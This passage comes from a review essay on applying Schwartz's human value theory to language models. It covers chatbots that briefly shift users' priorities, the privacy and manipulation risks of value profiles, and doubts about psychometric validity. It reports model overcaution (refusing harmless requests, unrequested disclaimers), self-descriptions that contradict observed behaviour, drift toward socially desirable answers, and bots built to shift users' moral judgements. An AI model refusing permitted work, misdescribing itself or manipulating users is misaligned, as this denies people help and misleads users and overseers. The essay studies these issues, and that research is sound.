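Descriptions in ordinary language can be more specific than Schwartz's categories. One description in the study mentions "High tolerance for offensive language". That may be very useful for predicting how someone rates offensive messages, but it is closer to an attitude than a value and wouldn't help much with a decision about work. Questionnaire profiles are more general, and researchers can compare them between people. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several values could explain the same ratings, in which case the model may guess.

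### Conversations that shift people's priorities

Matching a model to a profile assumes that the person's priorities stay fairly stable during the conversation. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that talking to a chatbot can briefly change those priorities. In each of three phases, their 200 US participants read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and answered a different third of the 57-item questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay.

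Only the second phase involved AI. Three groups of 50 people discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before writing their advice. Each conversation lasted at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The prompt described the model as a thinking partner, named no values and told it not to recommend a choice. A control group instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

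The main outcome was how much people prioritised personal over social values, calculated from their centred scores:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

The weights of 4 and 3 reflect the number of questions for each group of values. Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects are moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations.

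On the next task, done without AI, the chatbot groups scored almost the same as the control group, with differences ranging from −0.06 to +0.08. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's had risen by 0.11. That rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

Higher self-enhancement scores accounted for most of the original shift, and each phase measured these values with only three questions. Centred self-transcendence scores fell mainly because participants gave higher ratings overall. Their raw self-transcendence ratings changed little, so they didn't report caring much less about others.

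Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots passed on a Western emphasis on personal interests. This fits poorly with other evidence, because models usually rank power and achievement near the bottom. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, the unpersonalized advice also fit power-oriented users least well. The extra time and effort may be a better explanation. The chatbot groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second phase, compared with 9 for the control group, and had to put their thoughts into words. A control group that spent the same time writing notes would show whether the chatbot mattered.

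The study also doesn't show whether the shift affected the advice people gave, because the researchers did not score which option participants recommended. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but their advice did not become detectably more alike.

### The case for personalization, and its risks

Personalization spares users from having to override a chatbot's default values. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that representing people by values they endorse may be fairer than representing them by their demographic group, because people can reflect on and revise their values but can't choose where they were born. A profile written in plain language also lets users correct the system's assumptions about them.

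But advice that matches someone's values isn't necessarily better advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately measured consistency with the profile instead of asking whether users preferred the result. A person who asks what matters most in a difficult decision may want to hear about something they tend to overlook, which in the residency example could be the neighbours who need their medication.

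Most requests don't call for a value profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and classified only 92 as requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a clear conflict between values. This count leaves out conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or during other tasks. Even so, a company would have little reason to build profiles of all its users by default.

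A value profile is sensitive personal information, and users may reveal it in casual conversation without realising it or agreeing to be assessed. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people perceive models that infer their values, casual chats about a visit to a rodeo revealed stimulation and tradition as values, and a participant's guilt about their PhD pointed to achievement and self-direction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that systems need informed consent that users can withdraw, whether a profile comes from a questionnaire or from behaviour. A profile inferred from a chatbot conversation might also record a temporary shift as a lasting priority.

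Systems can work with less information. For two of the datasets in Sorensen and colleagues' study, assigning each person to one of eight shared descriptions predicted ratings about as well as an individual description did. With Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule, a user's device could store the full profile and send the model only the few values each question requires. The company would still learn something from each request, but it wouldn't need the whole profile at once.

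A value profile could also help someone manipulate the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect advice that fits a person's values to be more persuasive, but they did not test this. A salesperson or political campaign could use profiles to tell one person that a product or policy offers security and another that it offers freedom. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a bot instructed to shift people's moral judgements affected those judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

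Users may not notice such influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their priorities shifted. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling users when a system has tailored content to their values, but disclosure may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label listing the values a message appeals to would give readers more information, but none of these studies tested one.

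## Whether human value theories fit language models at all

A model could give stable answers, act on them every time, and still have nothing that Schwartz would call a value. Critics doubt that a theory of human goals applies to software at all. How much their objections matter depends on what a researcher wants to claim:

| Use of a value profile | Invented claim | What the researcher has to show |
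|---|---|---|
| Describing output | This chatbot's advice favours security over stimulation. | Careful readers find the same pattern in a fair sample of its advice. |
| Predicting conduct | Given its profile, this chatbot will advise most users to keep their jobs. | The profile predicts what the model does in new situations. |
| Attributing values | This chatbot cares about security. | A lasting goal in the model produces the pattern, rather than a role or a habit of phrasing. |

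Attributing values to a language model is harder to support than describing or predicting its outputs, because it requires explaining what produces the pattern in them. A description in terms of values can be true of a novel, even though a novel has no desires, and a prediction can be right even if nobody knows why it works.

### Values without needs

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human psychological tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their paper is mainly about intelligence and personality. Applied to Schwartz's theory, the argument is:

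1. Schwartz derives values from the needs to sustain the body, deal with others and keep a group alive.
2. A language model has no body to sustain and doesn't depend on a group for its survival.
3. A score measures a value in Schwartz's sense only if it reflects a goal that serves such needs.
4. A model's score for security therefore doesn't measure what a person's score measures.

In their review of the field, Ye and colleagues avoid the third premise by changing what the score is supposed to measure. They use "value" to mean a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", a systematic pattern in a model's responses. They do not claim that the model has experiences or a genuine psychological state behind the pattern.

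That reply is enough for describing output, but it drops the part of the theory that uses human needs to explain why values conflict. Someone who wants to be safe, for example, can't also take every risk. Without such needs, the main reason to expect the same conflicts in a model is that it learned from human writing. Researchers therefore have to test whether the circle holds for models instead of assuming it does.

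Advice is a partial exception, because it concerns the user's needs rather than the chatbot's. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job, no answer can fully serve both their safety and their wish for excitement. Schwartz's values are a sensible vocabulary for describing the chatbot's answer.

The objection is still a strong argument against attributing values to models, but it doesn't settle the matter. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove a model has no personality, and that researchers can only test whether the human theory explains models' answers as well as it explains people's.

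### A circle drawn from many people

Schwartz's circle comes from correlations across people, and such correlations don't show how any one person's values are organised. Fast typists, for example, may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, people who value tradition more may value stimulation less, even if the two are unrelated within any one person. If a language model counts as one respondent, the circle may not describe its values.

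It isn't obvious that a model is one respondent, however. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, noted that earlier researchers had treated models both as individuals and as populations, so the team tried both. When it used neither characters nor a preset first answer, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. (Factor analysis looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.)

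One reply to the objection is to use different prompts to create the missing population, as Rozen and colleagues did. But a human pattern across the characters a model plays doesn't show how the model's own answers are organised.

Evidence from inside a model addresses the objection more directly. The directions in *Steering Geometry* came from one model at a time and partly followed the circle. *GYROval* also lists a study of 30 models by Zhang and Han (2026), who used a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character or trait. The vector correlated at 0.67 with contrasts in answers to the 57-item Schwartz Value Survey, so the two share about 45% of their variation. This links survey answers to a model's internal activity, but a single direction can't show how a set of values is arranged.

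This objection matters to a developer who expects steering one value to shift neighbouring values, because that prediction is about how a single model is organised. It also matters to anyone who says that a model has a human-like value system. Someone who only wants to compare the advice of two chatbots can ignore it.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance, the condition that a test works the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a standard formula for the answer to one question:

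answer = α + λ × strength of the trait + random error

Here α is the answer when the trait's strength is zero, and λ, the factor loading, is how much the answer rises with each unit of strength. Suppose people's answers to a question about security follow 1 + 0.8 × strength, while a model's follow 3 + 0.3 × strength. At a strength of 4, both answer 4.2. At a strength of 2, a person answers 2.6 and the model 3.6. A researcher who applied the human formula to the model's 3.6 would estimate the model's strength as 3.25 instead of 2.

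The objection is that psychologists have estimated α and λ only for people, and that models' answers don't follow the human pattern where researchers have checked. If so, nobody can place a model's score on the human scale. Most of the evidence comes from personality tests.

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality test with many reversed items. For example, one statement is about being extraverted and another is about being introverted, so agreeing with both is contradictory. The team measured the tendency to agree with both, or *agreement bias*, by reversing the scores of the reversed items and subtracting their average from the average of the other items. A respondent who answers 5 to everything would get 5 − 1 = 4.

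The average bias among about a million people was close to zero, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's bias was within the human range but larger than that of 89% of people.

The team then gave a 60-item test to models playing different characters. People's answers to this test fall into five groups, one for each of the main personality traits. None of the models' answers clearly showed this grouping. This is a more serious failure than a shifted average, because the questions don't belong together for models in the same way as they do for people.

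Models may also choose answers that make them look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models saw more questions. On a bell curve, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations would move an average respondent to about the 88th percentile. The effect was larger in more capable models.

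The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items, so it can't reveal agreement bias by itself, but centring removes a tendency to agree equally with everything. Centring doesn't remove socially desirable answering, which would raise benevolence and lower power, the same profile that most studies report. If this bias grows as questions accumulate, asking each question in a new conversation should reduce it, but a single item's wording can still show which answer sounds better.

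Similar averages don't show that a test works the same way in models and people. Sühr and colleagues point out that people's average personality scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. If half of the items are reversed, a program that always answers 5 scores exactly 3, which is within that range.

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that human groups often fail the same test. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Alemán and Woods (2016), who warn that value scores from the World Values Survey lack even the lower levels of invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The short Portrait Values Questionnaire does better, and studies have found that it has metric invariance between countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find the highest level of invariance between their 49 groups either, so it would be unfair to demand it only of models.

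But this reply applies to only some comparisons. Without the highest level, researchers can still compare correlations between countries. Personality tests given to language models fail at the lowest level, which would rule out even comparisons of correlations. It is less clear whether value questionnaires fail as badly, since value anchoring produced a good match with the human circle of values in several models.

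Invariance between people and models matters less for predicting model behavior. A developer could ignore human scores and test whether higher-scoring models behave differently from lower-scoring ones.

### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras ran such a test in June 2026. Earlier studies had found that questionnaire answers poorly predict what models do, but those studies used human concepts, which might be the wrong ones for models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 questions about known chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times.

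Of these questions, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5. Factor analysis reduced them to 100 statements in five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about differences between the 25 models, as correlations:

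| Factor | Self-description and people's ratings | Self-description and judge models | People's ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions hardly matched either set of ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. The match looked closer for verbosity, but with only 25 models the 95% interval is wide (−0.18 to 0.70), and self-described verbosity was almost unrelated to reply length (0.12).

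Contreras concludes that borrowed human concepts can't be the cause of this gap. The result at least makes it unlikely that replacing Schwartz's values with better-chosen ones would be enough to make questionnaires predictive. But the five factors describe styles of answering rather than values, and 20 requests may be too few for every style to appear. Question format also matters. The other 60 questions each described a scenario with four possible responses, and models that scored high on the statements did not tend to score high on the matching scenarios (an average correlation of −0.07).

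The new questionnaire's structure is also less secure than its reliability suggests. The five factors were almost identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with a similarity of at least 0.957 out of 1, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that each model answers consistently. In a better test, which left out one developer at a time, most factors stayed similar, but verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. A stricter test of whether each question belongs only to its own factor gave a fit of 0.528, where psychologists usually want at least 0.90. Writing questions for models therefore didn't solve the structural problem found with human tests.

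In the ratings for responsiveness, judge models agreed with the models' self-descriptions much more than people did (0.53 against 0.18). This difference could be chance, since it is only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and Contreras did not correct for the number of tests. If it is real, it matters for studies that use value raters, because checking a model's self-description against another model's judgement can make a poor measure look accurate.

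### What human lists leave out

Even a questionnaire that worked perfectly would miss values that aren't on its list, such as accuracy and openness about uncertainty, which appear on Anthropic's axes. A correct profile of ten human values could therefore omit the values that matter most in an assistant.

The most systematic attempt to fill this gap borrows a method from psychology. Psychologists sometimes start from a dictionary instead of a theory, on the assumption that a language develops words for all the important differences between people. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, replaced the dictionary with text written by models. They proceeded as follows:

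1. A language model broke existing model outputs into short statements that express a view.
2. Another model named the values behind each statement. Together with words from an earlier study, this gave 1,183 different terms.
3. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept the more frequent term of each pair, which left 123.
4. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts, which gave 693 "respondents". Each answered 123 requests for advice, and ValueLlama rated the answers for all 123 values.
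5. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, sorted the values into five factors.

The earlier study, by Biedma and colleagues (2024), had simply asked models to list their values. According to Ye and colleagues, none of the 745 resulting words was close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism, although all three appear when models give advice. The next table shows the new factors and the Schwartz value most strongly related to each:

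| Factor | Terms with the strongest links | Most closely related Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | benevolence (0.65) |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | security (−0.78) |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | security (0.62) |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | achievement (0.66) |
| Rationality | objectivity, evidence, logic | universalism (0.47) |

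Four of the five factors overlap clearly with Schwartz's values. Risk-taking, for example, is close to his axis from openness to conservation, as it correlates at 0.59 with openness and −0.69 with conservation. Only rationality has no close counterpart. Ye and colleagues see this as a difference between models and people, and say it fits with models typically being more rational. But factors come from differences between respondents, so a high average among models would not create one. The study also included no people, and rationality might appear as a factor for them too if they rated the same 123 terms.

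The researchers also compared their factors with Schwartz's values on three tasks:

| Test | Five new factors | Schwartz's four broad groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the ratings (at most 1) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy in predicting which of two models is safer | 87% | 81% | 74% |
| Harmlessness after training towards the values | −1.26 | – | −1.40 |

The new factors did best on all three, but none of the systems fits the ratings well. On another measure of fit, which counts errors, the new factors did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's theory. The comparison also favours the new factors, because the researchers dropped terms that didn't fit them clearly, whereas an embedding model assigned terms to Schwartz's values by their meaning. The researchers measured the new factors' fit on the half of the data they hadn't used to build them, but splitting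 the 693 respondents doesn't test the factors on new models or prompts. The new factors' lead in predicting safety is small compared with the published spread of 9 to 16 percentage points.

Human lists may also omit less than the objection suggests. In a sample of 512 real conversations, chosen from types likely to involve values, at least one of Schwartz's ten values was relevant in 93%. However, a listed value can be relevant even when the list omits what matters most. Advice about a medical study, for example, could involve security while its most important quality is accuracy. For describing output, the simplest remedy is to keep Schwartz's values and add missing ones, as *Steering Geometry* did with objectivity. A longer list may also improve predictions, but it doesn't show that a model holds any of the values on it.

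### A second circle

Ye and colleagues report that their five factors also form a circle. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with each other, and risk-taking lies opposite rule-following, with a correlation of −0.55. This seems to support Schwartz strongly, because the values were drawn from models' own writing and still form the kind of structure he found in people.

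However, about nine in ten respondents (627 of 693) had an instruction based on Schwartz's theory. Ye and colleagues took 20 of their 21 prompts from Rozen and colleagues' work on value anchoring, and 19 of these tell the model to answer as an assistant that desires something from Schwartz's refined list, such as an exciting life. The circle may therefore reflect those prompts, or what ValueLlama has learned about values, rather than the models' own priorities.

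Five factors are also too few for a demanding test. They can be arranged around a circle in only 12 different orders, and the researchers did not predict one beforehand. In the published correlations, two different orders almost perfectly match the fall and rise that Schwartz's theory predicts:

- rule-following, rationality, social responsibility, self-competence, risk-taking
- rule-following, rationality, social responsibility, risk-taking, self-competence

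Each order has only one exception, a difference of 0.02, so the correlations don't determine whether self-competence belongs next to social responsibility or next to rule-following. Its position would matter to anyone using the circle to predict the side effects of steering.

The second circle shows that the opposition between caution and adventure appears in written advice even with words that Schwartz did not choose, but it is weak evidence that models have a circular value system of their own. Stronger evidence would require testing respondents who differ for reasons unrelated to Schwartz, such as models with different training or assistants for different professions, against an order that the researchers had published in advance.
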